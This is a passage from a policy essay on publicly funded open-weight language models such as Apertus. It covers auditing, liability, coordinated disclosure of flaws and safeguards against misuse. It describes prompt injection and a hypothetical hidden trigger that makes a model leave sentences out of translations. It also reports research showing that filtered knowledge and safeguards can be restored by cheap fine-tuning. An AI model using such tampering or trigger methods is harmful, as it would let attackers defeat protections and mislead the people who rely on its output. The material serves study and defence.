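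Tan and colleagues would make access for auditors a condition of public funding. Funders would also require developers to keep numbered versions of each model, so that auditors know which version they are testing, and would separate whoever supplies the computers from whoever is being evaluated. Tan and colleagues cite a scale of four assurance levels from AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which runs from limited outside testing at level 1 to assurance reliable enough to support an international treaty at level 4. They think publicly funded models could start at level 3 or 4.

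Fully open models already meet much of the access requirement, because an auditor can download the weights, data and intermediate versions without asking. But nobody is paid to audit them. Apertus would fail the separation test, because the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre both helps develop the model and supplies the computers.

Tan and colleagues also answer the objection that regulation would be cheaper. They argue that regulation can restrain companies but can't guarantee anyone access to a useful model. They cite GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope in response to those who expect public projects to be slow and badly run. Both are good examples of public technology, but a government agency has paid to operate each of them year after year, which is very different from funding a language model with a three-year grant.

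### The Public AI Inference Utility

Joshua Tan is also lead maintainer of the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that tries to put these principles into practice. It runs public models on donated computers and lets people use them through a website or their own software. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes the service as the official international deployer of Apertus, with more than 115,000 processor-hours set aside at launch across 20 clusters of computers. Metagov, an American non-profit, is legally responsible for the service. Public AI's *About us* lists its funders as Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, so "public" describes its purpose more than its funding.

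Hosting restores several powers that a developer gives up by publishing weights. Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* bans uses including fraud, malware, political manipulation and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The operator can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. It keeps technical logs for up to 90 days, which could help it investigate an attack. It can also replace a faulty model for all its users at once.

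Closing an account won't necessarily keep a person out, though, because Public AI offers the smaller Apertus 1.5 model without a login. Someone the Utility blocks can also download the same weights from Hugging Face. Hosting helps most with careless users and with people without the hardware or skill to run a model themselves.

It is also a very modest utility. The operator can "change, suspend, or discontinue" the service without liability and doesn't guarantee availability. The service has had no formal security audit, and the operator asks people not to use it for sensitive data, which rules out Ticino's migration office. The terms normally cap the operator's liability at $100 or the fees a user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Their "Enforcement and Appeals" section gives no way to appeal. These limits are understandable for a small non-profit with donated computers, but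 they leave the service well short of the public accountability that Tan and colleagues want.

### Does public funding justify stronger duties?

The simplest argument that public funding changes safety obligations is that taxpayers can't choose whether to pay. An investor who dislikes a company's attitude to safety can sell the shares, but a Swiss taxpayer can't stop funding Apertus. If a court orders a public university to compensate someone, the public pays again. This seems a good reason for funders to control risk, though it doesn't cover everyone at risk. People all over the world have downloaded Apertus, and someone it harms in Singapore has no vote in Switzerland.

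A funder is also in a good position to impose conditions, because it deals with a known recipient before anyone has released the weights and can withhold money. EU funders already require the OpenEuroLLM partners to put the EU flag and a prescribed sentence about funding on their public materials. Requiring them to publish an address for reporting flaws, and to staff it for five years, would be a small addition. The funder would have to pay for this work, or the partners would take the money from their research.

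In Switzerland and many other countries, public bodies must also give reasons for decisions such as refusing a permit, and the person affected can appeal. An office that can't explain how a translation affected its decision has trouble meeting that duty. This supports strong duties for Ticino as a user of Apertus. It gives less support for duties on the researchers who trained the model, because they don't make decisions about permits.

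Researchers can object that safety conditions threaten academic freedom, since a ministry that can block the release of a dangerous model might also block an embarrassing one. *Compliant by design*, by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes Apertus partly as a scientific project that gives students rare experience of building a modern model. It would be a pity to lose that experience because every student model needed the paperwork of a public utility. But the article also describes Apertus as an engine for future applications. Safety duties could reasonably begin when a project advertises its model to cantons and hospitals, because it is then doing more than publishing research.

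Small budgets are a more serious objection. The ETH Board's grant comes to 5 million francs a year for the whole initiative. Five safety engineers at 200,000 francs each, including overheads, would take a fifth of it. Computing time is scarce too. Ibrahim reports that Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources and that people disagree about the allocation. Heavy duties might lead a university to stop publishing models, and its users would probably move to a company's less documented model.

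Public funding can give the state a conflict of interest, because it may also regulate or use the model it pays for. The European Commission runs the programme that funds OpenEuroLLM and will also enforce the AI Act against whoever provides the project's models. Swiss public bodies fund, build and use Apertus. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m about a pilot at the Federal Supreme Court, which might later have to hear a case about the model. Officials who have backed a project may be slow to announce that it is unsafe, but a government that relies on a model also has reasons to want its faults found. An auditor with a separate budget and the right to publish would resolve much of the conflict without needing control over what the researchers study.

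### Can an injured person sue a public developer?

State immunity, which protects governments from some lawsuits, matters less than one might expect. Under Switzerland's Government Liability Act, federal institutions such as ETH Zurich can be liable for damage that their staff unlawfully cause while carrying out public duties. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the federal government pays if the institution can't.

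The word "unlawfully" makes such a claim difficult. When somebody loses only money, Swiss law normally treats the loss as unlawful only if it results from breaking a rule meant to prevent that kind of loss. It isn't obvious which rule a university breaks by publishing a model that sometimes mistranslates. The migration applicant would do better to appeal against the refused permit than to sue the model's developers.

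The US government has accepted liability for many wrongs by its employees but not for policy choices, which probably include decisions about what research to fund. Someone injured by an OMAI model would therefore have little chance of winning a suit against the NSF. Ai2, a private body, has no such immunity. The state universities that work with it may have some, depending on the state and the court. A foreign developer such as ETH Zurich might also claim immunity abroad, but many countries limit that protection to acts that only a state can perform, and companies publish models too.

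Research exemptions are a bigger obstacle in some cases. The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university model that only other researchers use could fall outside it altogether. Apertus probably couldn't, because a canton uses it for official documents. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion of non-commercial open-source software matters more to someone seeking compensation. A funder could narrow the resulting gap in compensation by paying for insurance as part of the grant.

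### Hedlin's proposal for safer American models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes something much larger than any of these projects. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin thinks that if the US banned open weights, the rest of the world would use the Chinese models. The US has an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and a strong group of safety researchers. Hedlin wants it to develop open models that lack dangerous capabilities and have safeguards that are hard to remove, and to share the methods with China.

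The main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed payment to any American developer whose open model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be about 130 times OMAI's total budget.

Existing public models would have little chance of winning that money. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss AI company Artificialy estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at release. Its developers' own figures are mixed. The larger version averaged 67.5 per cent on six general language tests, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but Ibrahim reports that it remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Ai2's models are also downloaded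 less. According to Tan and colleagues, its OLMo 3-7B had about 170,000 monthly downloads in January 2026, against 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. They found an exception in LAION, a non-profit that used public supercomputers to build an audio model with 14 million monthly downloads.

This matters for Hedlin's safety argument. A criminal looking for help with an attack will choose the most capable model available, so making Apertus safer does little to stop that person. A safer American model would help if businesses and developers switched to it and its methods were good enough for other developers to copy, but it wouldn't remove the Chinese models from anybody's computer. Weak models aren't harmless, and criminals can exploit the same abilities that make models like Apertus useful for cyber defence (Ibrahim, 2026, *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*).

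Hedlin's commitment would therefore mostly pay companies to produce a public good. That is fine, but small public projects could do part of the work for much less money. Researchers who control a model's training data can remove dangerous material, retrain the model and test whether the dangerous capability is gone. They can probably develop many such methods on small models before anyone tries them on large ones, and a fully open project can publish every step. Spending a few million dollars on that research might improve safety more than spending the same amount to make a public model slightly more competitive.

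Like an ordinary grant, payment on delivery gives the developer no further reason to maintain the model once the money arrives. The government could hold back part of the payment for several years and release it only if the developer handled reports and published corrections. Hedlin's second idea, that federal agencies should prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, may be better suited to upkeep. An agency needs corrections for as long as it uses a model, and it can require them in a contract that comes up for renewal.

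## Who finds, reports and repairs flaws in a released model?

A purchasing contract can require a developer to correct a model, but the developer first has to learn that something is wrong with it. The established routine for software is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and both sides keep it confidential until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. This works less well for downloadable models, because some of their flaws have no complete fix and the developers don't know who has copies.

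### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a process in which the finder first reports privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36 per cent of the vendors had no channel for reports. A finder may also have to write to several developers, because the same attack can work on different companies' models. Finders of flaws in open models have one advantage, because anyone can test a copy of Apertus on their own computer, while probing a company's hosted model may break its terms of use.

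The vendor then has to confirm the flaw and decide how urgent it is, a step known as triage. An ordinary program usually fails in the same way each time it gets the same input. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a request that fails once may then work fifty times. If a fault appears in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

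A developer who tries a request ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1 per cent of attempts. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 299 attempts, or about 3,000 if the fault appears once in a thousand attempts. After a repair, 299 clean attempts likewise show only that the fault's rate is probably below 1 per cent.

A useful report gives the exact request and the number of attempts and failures. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants were told what a model was meant to do, submitted statistical evidence that it did something else, and could have an independent panel settle disputes. The report should also say which copy of the model the finder tested. Featherless offers a compressed copy of the larger Apertus model (*Apertus v1.5 70B*, 2026), and compression can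 slightly change a model's answers, so a fault on that service might not appear on another.

A confirmed software flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Security staff can use the number to check whether they have an affected product. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. Longpre and colleagues count only two such entries so far. Entries are hard to write partly because each should list the affected versions. For a model with a hundred derivatives, someone would have to test each one, since further training may have removed the flaw, weakened it or left it unchanged.

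Some flaws may be impossible to fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Developers have struggled for years with one of these, prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Conventional computer systems also have unfixable weaknesses, which engineers manage by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding layers of protection. These methods help with models too, but the deployer controls the software around the model, where much of the protection belongs.

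Finally, the vendor, finder or coordinator publishes the flaw and any remedy, and deployers apply the remedy. CERT/CC assigns applying it to deployers alone, so software vendors depend on them too. But a deployer that uses a derivative model can't install the original developer's corrected weights without losing whatever the modifier added.

### FLARE-AI and the proposals behind it

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued that AI needed a structured process for flaws of all kinds, not only security vulnerabilities. For example, a model that treats one group unfairly may need correcting even if nobody has attacked it.

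*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors, proposes a broader system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) summarises its main parts as standard report templates, rules of conduct for testers, legal protection for good-faith testing, and coordination centres that distribute reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those that affect cybersecurity.

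Subscriptions seem especially well suited to open models. The developers of Apertus can't write to users they don't know about, but anyone with a copy could subscribe to reports about Apertus without telling the developers anything.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build some of this. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and bodies that coordinate disclosure. They also compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report.

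Four of the 12 systems are run by or for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about those companies' products. The table shows the other eight, which could in principle receive a report about Apertus. A hazard is anything that could lead to harm, and an incident is harm that has already happened.

| System | Accepts | Fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
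| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI | Incidents | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty service | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 19 | Yes | No |
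| AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents | All three | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework, without a public form so far | All three | 29 | No | Yes |

There are few good ways to report a fault in Apertus that could hurt people but has not yet done so, and that is not obviously a security vulnerability. Of the reporting systems with a public form, only 0DIN both accepts reports of faults that have not yet caused harm and coordinates with other organisations.

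The tool that Longpre and colleagues built accepts all of these reports. A finder first states whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the tool stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other reports require only six fields, though a finder can fill in up to 30, and later questions depend on earlier answers.

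The finder receives a file that other organisations' software can process. The tool suggests recipients based on the file's contents and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. A report about a security flaw in a particular model might go to both its developer and CERT/CC. The finder can also download the file without sending it to anyone. The service doesn't keep a central store of reports, which is sensible because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

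Several security researchers used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues clarified confusing wording and added missing options in response. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination. They also leave for future work the question of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. This is probably the biggest gap for open models, because a report tagged with the original model's name won't automatically reach anyone who has built on that model.

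Easier reporting also creates more work for whoever receives the reports. The security researchers warned that near-duplicate reports could flood the system, and a university team may not have anyone to sort them. Government guidance described by CPO Magazine suggests that outside intermediaries can supplement or replace a supplier's own reporting programme. That could suit a project like Apertus if somebody pays the intermediary.

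### Following a flaw through Apertus

Suppose an interpreter in Vienna is trying out the smaller Apertus 1.0 and notices that a translation is missing a sentence. The interpreter experiments and traces the fault to a particular run of broken symbols that poor scans sometimes produce. When the symbols appear before a sentence, the model leaves that sentence out in 30 of 100 attempts. Bad scans would trigger the fault by accident, but someone could put the symbols into a contract to hide a clause from a reader who relies on the translation.

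The interpreter writes to the contact address on the model's page. The developers can repeat the test and search their training data for the symbols. They might find thousands of scanned pages where the next sentence is missing.

Reaching the people who have copies is harder. The developers can put a warning on Hugging Face, where people will see it if they return to the page. If their privacy policy permits, the developers can also email the people who gave an address to download version 1.5. The project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, offers a newsletter, but people have to sign up for it.

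An outside developer has published a modified version, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion that works with more of the standard software for running models. Its page names the original model and also requires people to accept conditions before downloading. But any contact details collected there would presumably go to whoever made the conversion.

The canton of Ticino doesn't use the original weights either. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that the company Artificialy trained the smaller Apertus model further on translation data, finishing with manually translated texts and human feedback. The model's score in the company's tests rose from 90 to 94 per cent. But tests on clean text could easily miss the broken symbols. If the developers released corrected weights, Artificialy would have to either repeat its training on them or train its existing version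 to handle the symbols. The canton would then have to install the result in its own data centre.

The canton might also find the flaw first without Bajour hearing about it. About 100 cantonal employees were due to test the translation tool, and their feedback was to be used for improvements where possible. If one of them noticed the missing sentence, Artificialy might repair the canton's version without telling the developers of Apertus. Bajour would then keep using a faulty copy even though Artificialy had already worked out a solution.

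The table assumes that the interpreter reports the flaw to the developers and that they confirm it.

| Who | Must they act? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | No | Report it to the developers or a coordinator, or simply publish it |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL | Probably not, unless a steward's reporting duty applies | Warn users, find the cause and release new weights |
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Display the warning and help contact the makers of derivatives |
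| Public AI and Featherless | Only if their contracts or local law require it | Replace the model for all their users, or filter out the symbols |
| Artificialy | If its contract with the canton covers such faults | Retrain its version and supply it to the canton |
| Canton of Ticino | Once it knows, it must make sure its decisions don't rest on incomplete translations | Apply a workaround, install the repair and check past translations |
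| Someone who got a copy from a friend | Will probably never hear of it | Nothing, without knowing about the flaw |
| Migration applicant | Will probably never hear of it | Appeal, if the omission comes to light |

The applicant has the strongest interest in the truth but depends on the canton to recheck old translations, which takes more work than installing a repair.

### Repair after release

Releasing a new version is the most thorough repair available to the developers, but the new version may still contain old faults. The Swiss AI Initiative made Apertus 1.5 by training the 1.0 weights further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one, so anything that 1.0 learned, including a tendency to skip sentences, may remain.

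Personal details may survive in the same way, because filtering the later training data doesn't remove what the old weights have already learned.

Warnings take less time and money. CERT/CC counts advice and workarounds, as well as patches, as part of fixing a flaw. To prevent or catch missing sentences, deployers could remove the symbols before translation, or compare the number of sentences before and after and have a person check any mismatch. These workarounds don't require new weights, so they can also protect derivative models, including Artificialy's. The warning should include the affected versions and how often the fault appears, because a general statement that outputs may be inaccurate applies to every language model and wouldn't help a canton decide what to check.

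Developers need to know which models descend from theirs before they can warn the makers of those models. A few base models may support a large share of applications, so one inherited flaw could affect many of them at once, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

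Ancestry records could make these people easier to find. Most simply, modifiers can name the parent model when they publish a derivative, as the maker of the text-only conversion did. If they don't, researchers can sometimes identify the parent by comparing the models or by finding a hidden mark the developer put in the weights. Tse and colleagues also describe work on a searchable atlas of public models and their relationships. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can defeat these methods, but most modifiers have no reason to try. A platform such as Hugging Face could use the declared links to notify the owners of derivatives when the parent's page carries a serious warning.

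Such a system would still miss private derivatives, which may include the one in Ticino's data centre. It would also miss faults that spread through text rather than weights. If another developer trained a new model on Apertus's translations, that model might learn to skip sentences even though it isn't a derivative of Apertus. Catching that would require a record of training data.

### The missing output filter

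The original plan for personal data in Apertus relied even more heavily on deployers. The 2025 use policy, quoted in the discussion thread *Apertus*, promised an output filter in the form of a file of hash values, which are short codes calculated from pieces of text. The deployer's software would calculate codes for names or other details in an answer, compare them with the file, and remove any details whose codes matched. The file could therefore help block a person's details without listing them openly.

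A misspelt name could get through a filter like this, because changing one letter normally produces a completely different code. An attacker can also easily recover short details such as phone numbers from simple hashes, by calculating the code for every possible number and looking for matches. The developers would have to design the file carefully so that it didn't become a list of people who had asked for privacy.

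Even a perfect filter would work only where a deployer ran it. The filter sits outside the weights, so a deployer has to download it, connect it to the model's output and keep replacing it as new deletion requests arrive. The policy made each deployer responsible for its own handling of personal data. A deployer that missed an update would keep revealing details that others had blocked. Deployers are more likely to neglect this work because most of the benefit would go to the people named in the data.

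The developers have not yet supplied the file. According to its page for version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative instead relies on people replacing the weights regularly. This is more work for anyone with a derivative, because it means repeating the modifier's training and tests. Even if Ticino regularly adopted new versions, a working filter would let the canton act on deletion requests between releases.

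### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

Keeping a software flaw secret gives the vendor time to repair it. Finders often agree to wait 45 or 90 days before publishing it. By then, users can usually protect themselves by installing an update. A flaw in a released model may never be safe to publish, because some old copies will stay in use indefinitely.

The main argument for not publishing a flaw is that attackers may learn more from publication than deployers do. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of flaws can help adversaries when deployers have no way to reduce the risk. In the Apertus example, publishing the exact symbols would show a fraudster how to hide a clause in a contract, and the trick would keep working on every unprotected copy.

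But attackers may find the symbols anyway. They can test their own copies indefinitely without anyone noticing, and AI tools are speeding up the search for flaws. Keeping the flaw secret might then mainly prevent deployers from learning about it. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that too many organisations adopt AI without understanding its weaknesses and that disclosure can make them more aware. A migration applicant also needs to know about the flaw to challenge a decision based on a mistranslation.

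Keeping a flaw secret during repair is particularly difficult for a fully open project. If the developers of Apertus removed the bad scans from their public training data, anyone could compare the old and new versions and work out what flaw they were trying to fix. They could delay publishing the change, but the project would be less open until they published it.

The balance can be written as a simple condition. Suppose publication leads a share a of deployers to protect their copies completely, and multiplies the number of incidents on each remaining copy by k. Publishing reduces the total number of incidents if

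(1 − a) × k < 1

If 60 per cent of deployers protect their copies, publication helps as long as incidents on the other copies rise to less than two and a half times their previous level. If only 10 per cent do, a rise of about 11 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and incidents may differ in severity, but a practical workaround matters so much because it lets more deployers protect their copies. The case for publication is also stronger for flaws that mostly cause accidents. Publicity doesn't make scanners produce more broken symbols, for example, so incidents on unprotected copies may not rise much. They could rise enormously if the flaw is harmless until an attacker learns about it.

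The developers could disclose the flaw in stages. They could first announce that some translations omit sentences and recommend comparing sentence counts, without revealing the symbols. They could privately give Artificialy and the hosts the exact trigger so that they could test for it, and later publish everything so that unknown deployers and developers of other models could run the same test. This seems better than waiting for a complete repair that may never come. It would be less suitable for a flaw that helps a user obtain dangerous instructions, because the person running the model would then be the one who wanted to exploit it.

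The developers can propose a timetable, but the interpreter has no obligation to follow it and could post the symbols on social media that evening. Longpre and colleagues note that people already publish many methods of bypassing models' safeguards this way, sometimes irresponsibly. The interpreter would have some reason to wait if the developers replied promptly, set a firm date for publication and publicly credited the discovery.

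## What can be done about misuse when the weights cannot be recalled?

Coordinated disclosure does not help against someone who misuses a model on purpose, such as the fraudster writing letters with a private copy of Apertus. The developer can decide what the model learns and who receives it only until release. After that, it is up to platforms, governments, police and likely victims to limit misuse, and none of them can reach every copy.

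| When | Measure | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leave dangerous material out of the training data | The developer; a funder can require it |
| Before release | Test what the model can do without its safeguards | The developer and outside testers |
| Before release | Release in stages, or not at all | The developer |
| After release | Take down copies and derivatives | Platforms that store weights |
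| After release | Refuse service to abusers | Companies that run the model for others |
| After release | Enforce a licence's limits on use | Whoever holds rights under the licence |
| After release | Trace derivatives | Researchers, developers and platforms |
| After release | Restrict exports | Governments |
| After release | Investigate and prosecute | Police and prosecutors |
| After release | Protect likely targets | The targets, their suppliers and the state |

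### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Some developers filter the training data, removing documents on dangerous subjects before training starts. They do this because a model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer, and other people can remove the refusal. If the model never learned the answer, those people would first have to teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. A program first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology texts. Roughly 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training set. A small model trained to recognise dangerous biology then judged the rest, which took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for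 the main training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, including a lot of harmless biology.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The test questions covered topics close to biological weapons but were harmless in themselves. In the harder version of the test, where the models could not compare the possible answers, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

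The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text, which often destroys other safeguards by accident, did not restore the knowledge either. This second result matters for a modifier such as AI Singapore, which does not intend to make Apertus more dangerous.

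But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. A second safeguard reduced this problem, though no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right documents could also read them without a model, so the model may add less in such cases.

OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

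The two results don't necessarily conflict. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts somewhere in the remaining text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

Finer filters seem to work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked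 better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than any in these experiments.

Measuring resistance in training steps can make it sound greater than it is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing O'Brien's filtering would cost less than $100, and probably nearer $50, for someone with suitable text and the skill to train a model. The paper's own experiments used models that predict protein properties. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predictions about viral proteins but hardly affected their other predictions. Restoring the lost ability took more computing for larger models, but even for the largest it cost only about $80.

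Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, may have found a way to make it more expensive to restore knowledge filtered out of a model. They filtered out medical text and also trained the model against medical knowledge at intervals during its main training. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien's model, an attacker would pay about $1,000 instead of $50. Jaggi helps lead Apertus, which would be a natural place to try the method on a larger model.

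Even $1,000 is a small obstacle, and only one person has to pay it. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no technical skill. Filtering still seems worthwhile, since it costs the developer little and stops people who would only have asked the model a question. It probably works better if the developer doesn't publish a list of the removed documents, which is awkward for a fully open project.

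No filter of this kind would stop the fraudster, because a fraudulent letter requires only ordinary writing skills. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Computer security is also difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filters also have to work in every language in the training data, roughly 1,800 for Apertus.

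### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which fall into five groups:

- **Training data (three problems).** Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from a given body of text. It might work out something dangerous from documents that each look harmless.
- **Resistance to tampering (three).** When outsiders test methods for making a trained model forget something, even the best fail within several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.
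- **Testing (four).** Developers have no standard way to measure what a model could do after somebody has altered it, and they can't afford to try every alteration.
- **Staged release (three).** A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part, and the encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.
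- **Tracing (three).** Identifying marks often fail to survive ordinary changes to a model, and charting everything on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

It is unclear whether anyone can make tampering expensive enough to deter attackers. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big.

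Casper and colleagues also checked what developers say they do. Among ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, six came with some account of choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing versions that its own staff had deliberately made more dangerous. None of the ten developers mentioned staged release or tracing. The developers may have done more than they reported, but the researchers think private developers have little incentive to work on these safeguards, as Olson's theory would predict.

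### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A developer that is unsure about a model can let a few people use it before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026 because the model's abilities could serve attackers as well as defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the report on an earlier Z.AI model, GLM-4.5.

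During the first two stages, Z.AI could still monitor use, correct the model or withdraw it. Its partners could also use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could download it. But Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result, so it is hard to tell how much the delay achieved.

The 15 organisations that tested Apertus 1.5 before its release took part in a smaller version of this process. But they had the weights, and any of them could have leaked a copy, so hosted access is the safer first stage for a model that might prove dangerous.

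### When should a developer stop?

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 to help developers of the most capable open models decide whether to go further. They set the threshold for unacceptable risk by considering four factors together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, under what rules, and who can oversee them. For open weights the answer may be anywhere, under any rules or none.
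- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with no technical skill to organisations with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a well-resourced group had altered it, which may be much more than it does on the day of release.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher, for example, where companies that make DNA to order must check for dangerous sequences.

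The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that capacity. Tse and colleagues offer no formula, so developers have to make an overall judgement. An ability acceptable in a hosted model may be unacceptable in an open one, because the publisher of weights can't block an abuser as a host can.

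Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same ability may be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. But an open release reaches every society at once, so a developer would have to judge the model by the least prepared country it might reach, or accept that some countries will face more danger than they can handle.

The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model with open weights if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as access for approved researchers only, a hosted service, or a staged release. The developer must hold back a red model until a new assessment shows that the risk has fallen.

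A developer may put a model in the green zone and learn a year later that it belonged in the red. Tse and colleagues concede that "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses" because nobody can reverse the release. This means platforms, governments and likely victims have to protect themselves from a model the developer misjudged. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when others modify a model for harm.

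The zones are useful mainly because they make a developer consider the altered model before publishing anything. They do less to restrain a developer that badly wants to release, because the framework is voluntary and leaves much to judgement. Z.AI also has a conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework and would apply it to its own products. An independent assessment, perhaps required for a certificate, could reduce that conflict.

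### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools, is low. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little risk.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, assuming an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the specially trained model did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated that margin, because they had not given the rival open models the same extra training. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability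 to what was already available, and OpenAI went ahead.

The answer depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Drawing on studies from 2024 and 2025, Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months. Mozilla's 2026 estimate is about four months. If Mozilla is right, a leading open release gives everyone an ability that customers of a closed model had about four months earlier.

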